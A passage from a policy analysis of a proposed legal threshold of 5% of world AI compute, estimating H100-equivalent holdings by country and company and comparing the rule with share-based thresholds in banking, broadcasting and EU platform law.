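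"8-bit" means that each number takes up 8 bits of computer memory. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Epoch uses 8 bits because developers now widely run models in that format, and major labs also train models in it.

US export rules rate chips by total processing performance, which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. At 16 bits it runs half as fast, but each number is twice as long, so the score is the same. Most AI chips follow this pattern, so rating them at 8 bits or 16 bits hardly changes their relative weight in a compute total.

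An 8-bit number can be an integer (INT8) or a floating-point number (FP8). Huawei's Ascend 910C has no built-in support for FP8, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If a rule accepted only FP8 speeds, the regulator would have to use the chip's 16-bit speed instead.

| Format the rule counts | H100 (trillion operations per second) | Ascend 910C | One 910C equals |
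|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 990 | about 800 | 0.81 H100 |
| 8-bit, integers included | 1,979 | about 1,600 | 0.81 H100 |
| FP8, or 16-bit where a chip lacks it | 1,979 | about 800 | 0.40 H100 |

Josh You and colleagues assumed the value of 1,600 because Huawei has not published an 8-bit figure. They estimate that Huawei produced about 600,000 of these chips in 2025. Using the table's ratios, those chips are equivalent to about 485,000 or 240,000 H100s, depending on a definition that most legislators would overlook.

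A different unit could also change which companies exceed 5%. Peak speed ignores memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal when a model serves many users. Epoch's newer index estimates how many AI agents a chip can serve at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian press report on the index, notes that Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's peak 8-bit capacity in mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity to run agents. A company with 4% of world compute by peak speed, all of it in typical Blackwell chips, would hold 4% × 73/50, or 5.8%, by the agent index. A company with 6% by peak speed and no Blackwell chips would drop to 3.2%.

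The agent index is arguably more relevant to a regulator worried about large numbers of AI agents. But it depends on a model of one kind of workload, and in a test with the AI model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output. Peak speed is cruder, but anyone can check it on a specification sheet. Epoch AI considers H100-equivalents most accurate for training, where raw speed is usually the bottleneck. For now, anything more elaborate than peak speed would be hard to justify for a legal threshold.

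### Other processors and idle chips

The total should exclude ordinary processors. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that cars, washing machines and laptops contain enormous numbers of chips that are useless for training a large model. Epoch leaves out gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars, though some AI developers use gaming GPUs. It also leaves out the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are few compared with Google's and Amazon's. A law would need to define which chips count, using a list of models or a minimum speed.

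National statistics often combine all kinds of computing into one total. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China aimed for 300 exaflops of national compute in 2025, measured in 32-bit arithmetic. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second. An H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so the target equals about 4.5 million H100s. Mistakenly dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed would give about 150,000.

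Installed capacity also differs from capacity in use. The law should count working chips that sit idle, for the same reason that cloud providers should report reserved ones, and because use would be harder to measure. For China, ChinaTalk assumed that 40–70% of the chips deployed to serve users are busy, but that only 10–30% of the whole fleet is busy at any moment. It based both ranges largely on conversations.

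### The world total and its growth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, gives 17.1 million, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. Epoch later estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. The estimates probably differ because of their cutoff dates and revisions such as the one for TPUs.

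These figures do not independently confirm one another. The AI Index reports growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, the same rate as in Emberson's Epoch article, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and its breakdown by chip supplier also matches Epoch's. The AI Index seems to use Epoch's data from an earlier date. Press reports add confusion by dropping the word "equivalent". *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, cites Epoch for "about 20 million AI chips" in the world's data centers in 2026, which may or may not be the same quantity.

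Epoch has also published two growth rates that measure different things. The total stock of AI compute has doubled about every seven months since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch estimates that quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 was new. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

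Based on the sales figures, the total would reach roughly 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 if buyers add 2.5 times as much compute as they did in 2025. They added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, tripling the total to 20 million, and would add about 33 million in 2026. The total would grow just over 2.6 times, in line with the rate Epoch AI found between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Another tripling would bring it to 60 million. Growth can be uneven from quarter to quarter. For example, Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

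The total is growing so fast, at 2.6 times a year, that the date of each figure matters as much as the count. The total rises by about 27% in three months, so a company with 5% of today's total would appear to have 6.4% if the regulator divided the company's current holdings by last quarter's total. Such mismatches can easily happen because chip companies' fiscal quarters end on different dates. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, and Broadcom's ends around the start of November. Epoch corrects for this by assuming that sales are spread evenly across each quarter.

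### Designers' shares and companies' holdings

The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, has quoted the AI Index as attributing 67% of world AI compute to Nvidia, 18% to Google and 11% to Amazon. These are shares by chip designer. Business Today describes Nvidia as providing over 60% of the capacity, and Emberson's underlying total adds up chips "across all major designers".

The numbers would be badly wrong as estimates of how much compute each company owns. Nvidia sells nearly all its chips and rents back some of the compute it uses, so Josh You and colleagues conclude that it owns very little hardware. Although Nvidia has the largest share in the breakdown, it would probably fall below a 5% threshold based on ownership. Google's 18% understates its holdings because it also buys Nvidia chips, and it owned about a quarter of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The breakdown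 omits Microsoft and Meta, which own large numbers of other companies' chips.

### How much is in the United States

"US compute" can mean the chips located in the United States or the chips that American companies own anywhere. A data center that Microsoft builds in Europe adds only to the second total. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Virginia count toward the first total, and also toward the second if their owner is American. Location is the more natural basis for a national threshold, because a US regulator can inspect a building in Texas much more easily than one in Malaysia.

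No public dataset gives the number of AI chips in the United States, but two indirect calculations give a plausible range. The research firm IDC expected the United States to make up about 76% of world spending on AI infrastructure in 2025, or $254 billion of $334 billion, according to IT-Online's *AI infrastructure spending is breaking records* (2026). If the chips were distributed like the spending, about 15 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents would be in the country. This estimate may be too high or too low because a dollar buys more compute in some chips than in others, and the spending covers only one year.

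The other calculation starts from ownership. The five largest American hyperscalers and SpaceX own about 74% of world compute. If they keep a fifth of it abroad, which is only a guess, they have about 12 million H100-equivalents in the United States. Smaller American cloud companies' compute would add to that total.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026, if growth continues |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 20 million | about 53 million |
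| Located in the United States (60–76%) | 12–15 million | 32–40 million |
| 5% of the world total | 1 million | about 2.7 million |
| 5% of the US total | 600,000–760,000 | 1.6–2.0 million |

Electricity figures are easier to find but are a misleading measure of AI compute. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives 56 gigawatts of operating data center capacity in the United States and 24 in China. The AI Index figures imply that AI data centers used about 1.7 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 56 gigawatts would power 32 million H100-equivalents, far more than the world had at the end of 2025. Much of the American capacity must therefore serve websites, company databases and other ordinary computing.

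### China, smuggled chips and secret sites

China is the largest source of uncertainty in any list of national totals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting chips they had bought legally, smuggled in, obtained from domestic makers or rented abroad. The author was confident only that this estimate was right within a factor of ten. The total inside China is lower because the rented chips are in other countries.

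A colleague at ChinaTalk reached nearly the same number from the demand side, without having seen the first result. The colleague estimated that serving Chinese users and training Chinese models required about 558,000 chips, then assumed that 20% of the whole fleet was in use at any time, which gives a total of 2.8 million. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring only to the extent that 20% is right, since the total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

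Estimates of Huawei's production also differ widely. The US Commerce Department put its 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, while Josh You and colleagues put it at about 800,000, equivalent in computing power to 530,000 H100s. The lower estimate may include only chips made entirely within China. Even if Huawei made only 200,000 chips in total that year, the world total of 20 million H100 equivalents would fall by about 400,000, or 2%.

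Smuggling similarly distorts the national figures but not the world total. An Nvidia chip that a dealer buys in Malaysia and ships illegally to China is already in Nvidia's revenue, so the world total includes it, but Epoch AI does not count smuggled chips as Chinese. Customs records suggest the scale of smuggling on this route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. At about $35,000 per chip with its server, the $3.2 billion difference would be roughly 90,000 chips, or less than half a percent of the world total. Other routes may be larger.

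Satellite images can test some of these estimates. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) studies a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among China's largest AI data centers. Epoch counted and measured the cooling units on the buildings, calculated how much heat they could remove, and worked out the electrical power from that, as the Spanish technology site Xataka explains in *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. It then used Huawei's chip sales, allowing for the delay before installation, to estimate which chips were inside, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Epoch checked its power estimate against the campus's 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators.

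Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of the operating part of the campus at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch inferred from signs in the images, such as moving cooling fans and parked cars, that one building was running in June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August.

The estimate still depends on details that satellite images can't show. Epoch assumes that about 76% of the rack space is occupied, based on a reported rate for the wider area. The total would be about 107,000 H100-equivalents if every rack were full and 53,000 at half occupancy. The type of chip matters even more. SemiAnalysis considers Nvidia's latest chips about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so if the buildings secretly held Nvidia's, the same electricity could support about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

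Counting large sites like Horinger will not determine China's total. Horinger holds only about 3% of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk gives for China, so the rest must be spread over many other sites or rented abroad. Missing sites of this size would have little effect on the world total. Even if ten of them were full of chips absent from every sales estimate, they would add only 4%, and a company with a measured share of 5% would really have 4.8%.

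Uncounted chip production in China probably won't be large enough to change the world total much in the near future. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei has trouble obtaining. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China produced in 2028, its output that year would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

For military and intelligence sites, disclosure is a bigger problem than counting. If an agency buys chips from Nvidia, the purchase is in the sales data, although outsiders cannot tell who has the chips or where they are. A law should state whether the total includes these chips. If it does, publishing an exact total could let people work out military holdings by subtracting civilian ones, so the government might have to round the published figure.

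These national uncertainties would matter much more for a rule that compares countries. In December 2025, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed export limits that would cap China's AI compute at 10% of America's. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million for China and an American total of 12–15 million would already put China at roughly 20%, but nobody could say with confidence how far it exceeded the cap.

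### What a measured 5% could really mean

Suppose a regulator measures a company's share at exactly 5%. The company's compute could be 10% higher or lower than the estimate, and the total could be 25% higher or lower. The extreme cases are:

lowest share = 5% × 0.90 ÷ 1.25 = 3.6%

highest share = 5% × 1.10 ÷ 0.75 = 7.3%

The two errors are unlikely to be at their largest at the same time. If they are independent and normally distributed, and the 10% and 25% figures are 90% ranges, the 90% range for the share is about 3.9% to 6.8%. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty in the total, so measuring the company's compute perfectly would narrow it only to 4.0–6.7%.

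Even in the extreme cases, a regulator could be certain that a company is over 5% if it measured the company's share at more than 6.9%, and certain that it is under 5% if it measured less than 3.4%. A company with a measured share between 3.4% and 6.9% could challenge the result.

The errors in a company's compute and in the world total are not fully independent, though, and some partly cancel in the share. If Epoch overestimates the price of Nvidia's chips, it undercounts them both in the world total and in the fleet of a company that bought them, so the company's share changes less than either number. The same mistake would make the share look too high for a company that uses mostly TPUs.

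The law could remove most of the legal uncertainty by defining the threshold as 5% of the total that the regulator has published, instead of 5% of the true total. If the published total is 20 million H100-equivalents, every company knows that the threshold is 1 million, and only the count of its own chips remains in dispute. With a 10% error in that count, the result is in doubt between about 910,000 and 1.1 million. The published total could still be wrong, so the threshold might really be 4% or 6.7% of the true total, but that matters less because 5% was an administrative choice to begin with. The regulator would need to publish its method, because a change in assumptions, such as Epoch's revision for TPUs, could otherwise move companies across the threshold even if no one had bought a chip.

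### Checking the numbers

A regulator would have four main sources of evidence, and none is reliable alone.

| Source | Most useful for | What can fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Chips a company controls, including rented ones | Omitted sites or subsidiaries, outdated counts, planned capacity reported as built |
| Chip sales records | The world total | Resale and smuggling, wrong assumptions about prices and models, designers outside the count |
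| Power and satellite data | The size and progress of a known site | Empty racks, ordinary computing, unknown chip types, sites hidden in existing buildings |
| On-site checks | The exact chips in one building on one day | Chips moved between visits, undeclared sites, refusal of access abroad |

Companies' public statements are weaker evidence than reports required by law. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* describes satellite images suggesting that the site had about 350 megawatts of cooling, although xAI had claimed a gigawatt. A company seeking investors has reason to exaggerate its compute, but one close to a 5% threshold would have reason to understate it.

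Requiring chipmakers to report their sales would immediately improve on Epoch's estimates. Nvidia and Broadcom know how many chips they ship and to whom, so a regulator with access to their records would not have to estimate prices. It could then require buyers to report resales and the location of each chip. The regulator could not compel Huawei to report, so it would still depend on estimates like ChinaTalk's for China.

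Sales records, data center reports and power data are most useful together. In a hypothetical example, sales records show that buyers acquired 15 million H100-equivalents for use in the United States, but data centers report only 13 million. The missing 2 million might be in warehouses, in servers awaiting installation, in another country or in unreported buildings. Inspectors could compare serial numbers at a sample of sites with the sales records, and use power data to look for large buildings that had filed no report.

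## Which companies a 5% threshold would cover

Public estimates are good enough for a provisional list of companies, though too rough for enforcing a law. At the end of 2025, a 5% threshold based on ownership would have covered Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, with Oracle almost exactly at 5%. A threshold based on use would have covered OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Google and Meta are the only companies clearly covered under both.

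### Estimated holdings at the end of 2025

The table below gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. The ownership shares are fractions of the 20 million sold by then. The use shares are fractions of the roughly 16 million that were running, assuming installation takes one quarter. "Used" means chips whose work the company directs, including rented ones. For Google and Meta, this includes chips used for advertising and other products as well as those used by their AI labs.

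Shares of American compute are harder to calculate, because Epoch AI does not track where each company keeps its chips. The table therefore gives each company's highest possible share, assuming that all its chips are in the United States.

Customs records now allow a narrower estimate of the American total than the 12–15 million implied by spending and ownership. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reproduces the yearly figures, which are 60–63% for 2022 to 2024 and about 72% for 2025. Applying these rates to the 7 million H100-equivalents sold before 2025 and the 13 million sold during it gives about 13.7 million in the country at the end of 2025, of which about 11 million would have been running.

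| Company | Owned | Share of world | Share of US, at most | Used | Share of world | Share of US, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 36% | 2.3 | 14% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17% | 26% | | | |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 18% | | | |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 17% | 1.8 | 11% | 16% |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 7% | | | |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 6% | | | |
| SpaceX | 0.55 | 2.8% | 4% | 0.62 | 3.8% | 6% |
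| OpenAI | Almost none | | | 1.74 | 10.9% | 16% |
| Anthropic | Almost none | | | 1.19 | 7.4% | 11% |
| All Chinese companies together | Just over 1 | Just over 5% | | | | |

Blank cells mean that there is no sound estimate. The Chinese row covers only chips bought through official channels.

The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are rounded. With Google's and Meta's, they add up to 14.3 million, which matches the 71% of world compute that Epoch AI gives for the five companies together. The individual figures are less certain than the total because Nvidia doesn't say how much each company pays, only that hyperscalers bring in roughly half of its data center revenue. Epoch divides the revenue using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. For 2025, this gives about 21% to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle.

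The figures for CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, and for SpaceX are more reliable because they are based on company filings. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024 and 850 megawatts of capacity a year later, so estimates of how many chips it added should have little error.

### Coverage at 1%, 5% and 10%

| Threshold | Covered as owners | Too close or unknown | Covered as users | Too close or unknown |
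|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave, SpaceX | Individual Chinese companies | Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX | Microsoft, Amazon, individual Chinese companies |
| 5% | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | Oracle, CoreWeave | Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic | SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon |
| 10% | Google, Microsoft | Amazon, Meta | Google | OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon |

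A law covering any company above 5% on either measure would have applied to at least six companies and at most nine, far fewer than the mathematical maximum.

The list of owners at 5% is probably complete. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined, so none of those could be close to 5%. The 1% list is less complete, because some cloud companies outside the table may have the 200,000 H100-equivalents needed to reach 1%. Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents of training capacity in September 2025, would fall below the 1% threshold.

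A small counting error could decide whether a 5% threshold covers Oracle. Until April 2026, Epoch's database counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once for Oracle and again under "Other" owners. Epoch AI (2026) reports that this inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The correction lowered a 5% threshold from about 1.05 million to 1 million, and Oracle has just over 1 million. If the threshold had been law, the correction might have made Oracle subject to it without any change in its data centers.

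CoreWeave is easier to measure, but whether it crosses 5% depends on which total the law uses. It owned about 852,000 H100-equivalents, or 4.3% of the chips sold. About 781,000 of them were running, which is 4.9% of all running chips if installation takes one quarter and 6.5% if it takes two. The share held by SpaceX's AI lab, SpaceXAI, would rise from 3.8% to 5.1% if installation takes two quarters rather than one.

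At a 10% threshold, or 2 million, Meta's owned fleet is the closest case, with a 90% range of 1.87 million to 2.84 million. Meta is more likely to be above the threshold than below it, because most of that range is above 2 million and the figures leave out the hundreds of thousands of chips that Meta has designed and deployed for itself. OpenAI's range is 7.8% to 13.7% of running chips.

A 5% threshold based on American compute would change the results mainly for the smaller owners. By the estimate above, 5% of the chips in the country is about 685,000. To fall below that, Meta would have to keep about 70% of its chips abroad, but Oracle only about a third. CoreWeave would be above the threshold if at least 80% of its chips were in the United States. SpaceX's 554,000 chips in Memphis are fewer than 685,000, but they were almost exactly 5% of the American chips that were running.

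### Companies that mainly rent out their chips

Oracle and CoreWeave sell computing capacity and are not known for training frontier models. Epoch estimates that about half of the Nvidia compute Oracle bought in the first three quarters of 2025 went to the Abilene campus that serves OpenAI. CoreWeave received 72% of its 2025 revenue from one customer, almost certainly Microsoft. A threshold based on chip ownership would therefore impose model audits on Oracle and CoreWeave, while the companies using their chips might not be audited.

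Amazon and Microsoft are harder to classify because they supply compute to other AI developers and also build their own models. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic may have used around 58% of the capacity of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch has no estimate of the compute used for Amazon's own models. It describes the AI labs at Amazon and Microsoft as much less advanced than Google's and Meta's and presumes that they use much less compute.

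Microsoft could still exceed a 5% use threshold, which was 800,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Under a control rule, the chips that run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers would probably count toward Microsoft's share. Epoch's high estimate for these chips is a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, or about 435,000. To reach the threshold, Microsoft would need to use another 365,000 for its own research and products, about a tenth of what it owns. That is plausible, but confirming it would require Microsoft's internal records.

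### Meta's advertising chips

Meta is clearly above the 5% threshold if the law counts the chips it uses to choose posts and advertisements. Counting every chip it directs, Meta had about 1.8 million, or 11% of the running total. If the law counts only the chips used by Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that works on frontier AI, Meta could fall below the threshold. The central estimate for those chips is 996,000, or 6%, with a 90% range of 3.8% to 10.2%.

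There is little evidence for this division. It includes an offhand remark on a podcast that recommender systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs, and a SemiAnalysis model in which about half of Meta's new compute in 2025 went to the lab. Early that year, Meta said most of its capital spending would go to its core business, but that category includes spending unrelated to AI. Epoch assumes the lab's share was between a third and four fifths, and calls the estimate rough.

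A regulator could demand better figures on how Meta divides its compute, but Meta would control those figures because it decides which projects belong to which division. Counting all of Meta's chips avoids that problem, but it also treats Meta as a very large AI developer in years when it uses most of those chips to rank advertisements.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic owned none or almost none of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, but together they used about 18% of the chips that were running.

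The estimate for OpenAI is more reliable. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch converted to 1.74 million H100-equivalents using Nvidia's sales for each year. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million. Both figures put OpenAI well above 5%.

The estimate of Anthropic's compute is based on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. If its compute was also 42% of OpenAI's, Anthropic had about 730,000 H100-equivalents, or 4.6% of the running total, and would have fallen below the 5% threshold.

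The higher figure is likely closer. Anthropic's capacity may have grown mostly late in the year, and the Amazon and Google chips it rents are cheaper than Nvidia's. Two Amazon campuses probably supplied it with 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and it rented many other chips as well. Anthropic was probably covered, but a court would want stronger evidence than a memo from a rival company.

### DeepSeek and the Chinese holders

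DeepSeek would be far below the threshold. No sound estimate of its total compute exists, but its training compute gives a sense of scale. About 3,100 H100s running at 40% of top speed could train DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 90 days, and that number is 0.02% of the chips running at the end of 2025. DeepSeek needs many more chips for experiments and serving users, but even fifty times as many would be less than 1% of the total.

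DeepSeek would have needed almost every AI chip that Chinese companies had officially bought to own 5% of world compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that those chips made up just over 5% of the total, less than the share owned by any one of the largest American hyperscalers. Smuggling may have added another 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Even at the top of that range, a single company would need nearly 40% of all Chinese-owned chips to reach 5%.

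Rented chips raise the Chinese total further. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including about 1 million in foreign clouds, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. If world sales grew 2.6-fold each year, about 32 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the middle of 2026, and a Chinese company would have needed at least a third of the Chinese total to reach 5%. A large company such as ByteDance, which rents from Oracle, could well exceed 1%, but no published figure shows that it does.

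The same study found that the United States had about 16 times as much training compute as China, while the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about six and a half months. A share threshold would therefore exempt developers that are only months behind the companies it covers. Lowering the threshold to 1% would probably still exempt DeepSeek and would add CoreWeave and Oracle to the owners covered.

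### Changes during 2026

The list for the end of 2025 is already out of date, though the leading users are probably still on it. OpenAI president Greg Brockman testified that the company's 2026 compute budget was $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to more than triple as a result. That would keep its share at 10% or more if the world total grows about 2.6 times.

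Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year. But spending is a poor guide to how many chips the company has, because rental prices vary. At $1.50 an hour, a typical contract price for an H100-equivalent in 2025, $10 billion would rent about 3 million of them for a quarter. Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for chips, or about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent. At that price, $10 billion would rent only about 1 million.

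Installed capacity is a safer basis. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic gained about 280,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceX's Colossus 1, and its Amazon campus in Indiana grew by about 200,000. If Anthropic also kept all its earlier capacity, it had at least 1.67 million H100-equivalents by midyear, not counting any other capacity it added. That is 6.6% of the roughly 25 million running at the time.

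SpaceX came closer to the 5% threshold for owners. Its 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 were about 4.4% of the chips sold and 5.5% of those running. Excluding the chips rented to Anthropic, SpaceXAI's share of running chips was 4.3%, and Google's rental from October reduces it further. Epoch forecasts that Colossus 2 will reach 1.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2027, but a regulator should not count the added chips until they are working.

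### Comparison with the revenue tests

The $500 million revenue test in the California, New York and Illinois laws would not exclude any of the nine American companies in the table. Even CoreWeave, one of the smallest, had $5.1 billion in revenue in 2025. Coverage therefore depends almost entirely on the 10²⁶ FLOP test, which excludes Oracle and CoreWeave unless they train a model with that much compute themselves.

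Published estimates put only Anthropic and SpaceXAI above 10²⁶ operations so far. OpenAI and Google have almost certainly passed it too, since OpenAI's whole chip fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed that many operations in under two days. It is less clear whether Meta has. Its Llama 3 405B took only about twice as much compute as GPT-4, well below the threshold, and no reliable public estimate exists for its newer models.

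The state laws therefore probably apply their heaviest duties to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, and perhaps to Meta. A 5% use threshold would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and perhaps SpaceXAI. These five developers probably also had the most compute in 2025 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). For now, a regulator would gain little by replacing the state tests with a use threshold, and would have to estimate the world's compute to do so.

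The top tier of the July FRONTIER Act text, with its three-year tests of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending, would cover a similar list of companies. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025. Google's parent company spent $16.8 billion that year on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research. Anthropic has spent about $28 billion on compute since the start of 2024, probably more than half of it on research and training. SpaceX is a less clear case, because its AI division reported only $1.2 billion of research and development in 2024.

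The lists are likely to diverge as training gets cheaper. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $30 billion in early 2026, so the six probably earn at least $3 billion in total, an average of $500 million each. Some may already pass the revenue test. Any company that passes it would become a large frontier developer under the state laws as soon as it trained a model using 10²⁶ operations, which takes about 32,000 H100s for three months. A 5% threshold would exempt the same company until it controlled more than a million H100s.

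## Share thresholds in banking, media, platform and export law

A 5% compute threshold would be new in AI law, but lawmakers have regulated banks and broadcasters by their share of a total for decades. The table lists five share-based rules from outside AI.

| Rule | What is divided by what | Who publishes the total | How often the total changes | What crossing the line does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
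| EU Digital Services Act | A service's monthly EU users ÷ the EU population | Eurostat, the EU's statistics office | Yearly, but the legal threshold moves only after a 5% change | Triggers risk assessments, audits and other duties |
| Scoring of global banks | A bank's amount on each of 13 indicators ÷ the sum for a sample of large banks | The Basel Committee | Yearly | Requires extra capital |
| US deposit cap | Deposits after a purchase ÷ all deposits in insured US banks | The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | Quarterly | Blocks the purchase |
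| US liabilities cap | Liabilities after a purchase ÷ those of all US financial companies | The Federal Reserve | Yearly | Blocks the purchase |
| US television cap | Households in the markets a company's stations serve ÷ all US television households | Nielsen, a private company | Yearly | Blocks new station licenses |

### Online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 places extra duties on any online platform or search engine that averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which was 10% of the EU's 2020 population of about 447 million. Companies publish their user numbers at least every six months, and the European Commission designates the services above the threshold. Four months after it learns of its designation, a service must assess the risks it creates for society, take steps to reduce them and pay for a yearly independent audit.

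Article 33 of the Act expresses the share as a number, 45 million. If the population rises or falls by at least 5%, the Commission must reset the threshold to 10% of the new population, rounded to a whole million. Growth to 470 million would move it to 47 million. By 2025 the population had grown by less than 1%, so the threshold had not changed.

The same mechanism would work badly for compute, because world AI compute has recently grown about 2.6 times a year, or 5% every 19 days. A 5% share of compute could cover at most 20 firms, but the Act's 10% threshold does not limit the number of services covered, because one person can use many of them. The Commission has designated more than 20.

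Companies have disputed their user counts even where the population figure is official. The retailer Zalando sells its own goods and also hosts other sellers, and only the hosting makes it a platform under the Act. Zalando said that around 30 million people a month saw other sellers' offers, while the Commission counted all of its more than 83 million users. In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission because Zalando could not show which users had seen only its own goods. A compute law could similarly count all of a company's AI chips if the company cannot separate them by use.

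A week later the Commission lost a different case, brought by Meta and TikTok, over the yearly fee that large platforms pay for their own supervision. The fee depends on user numbers, and the Commission had set out its counting method in the individual fee decisions. The court held that it should have adopted the method through a general rule. For compute, this is a reason to settle the conversion into H100-equivalents and the attribution rule before the regulator sends any firm a notice.

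### Global banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, uses shares to identify banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system. Its sample contains the 75 largest banks by total exposures, a broad measure of size, plus any others from the previous year's list. Each indicator has the same formula:

indicator score = the bank's amount ÷ the sample total × 10,000

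A score of 100 therefore means 1% of the sample total. The 13 indicators fall into five categories, each making up a fifth of the final score. If a hypothetical bank had exposures of €2 trillion and the sample total were €100 trillion, it would score 200 for size, which would add 40 points to its final score.

| Category | Bank's weighted average share | Category score | Points at 20% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
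| Size | 2.00% | 200 | 40 |
| Activity across borders | 2.75% | 275 | 55 |
| Links with other financial companies | 1.50% | 150 | 30 |
| Services that are hard to replace, such as payments | 1.50% | 150 | 30 |
| Complexity | 1.80% | 180 | 36 |
| Final score | | | 191 |

A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list. If it scores between 130 and 229, it must hold extra capital worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for how likely they are to lose value). If the bank in the example has €800 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs another €8 billion of capital. The requirement rises in steps to 3.5% for scores of 530 to 629.

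This score has the same weakness as a compute share. If the sample totals grew by half while the bank stayed the same size, its score would fall to 127 and the bank would leave the list. In an industry that grows 5% a year, the bank would take nearly eight years to drop below 130. If the totals grew as fast as AI compute has recently, it would take less than five months.

The Federal Reserve's 2015 rule for the largest American banks uses a bank's Basel score to decide whether the rule covers it. The Fed then calculates the bank's capital requirement in two ways and applies the higher result. The first calculation uses the Basel score. The second multiplies the bank's own figures by fixed coefficients, so its score doesn't fall just because its competitors grow, and also includes its reliance on short-term funding. The Fed argued that fixed coefficients would make planning easier, but large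 banks have complained that ordinary economic growth pushes their scores up.

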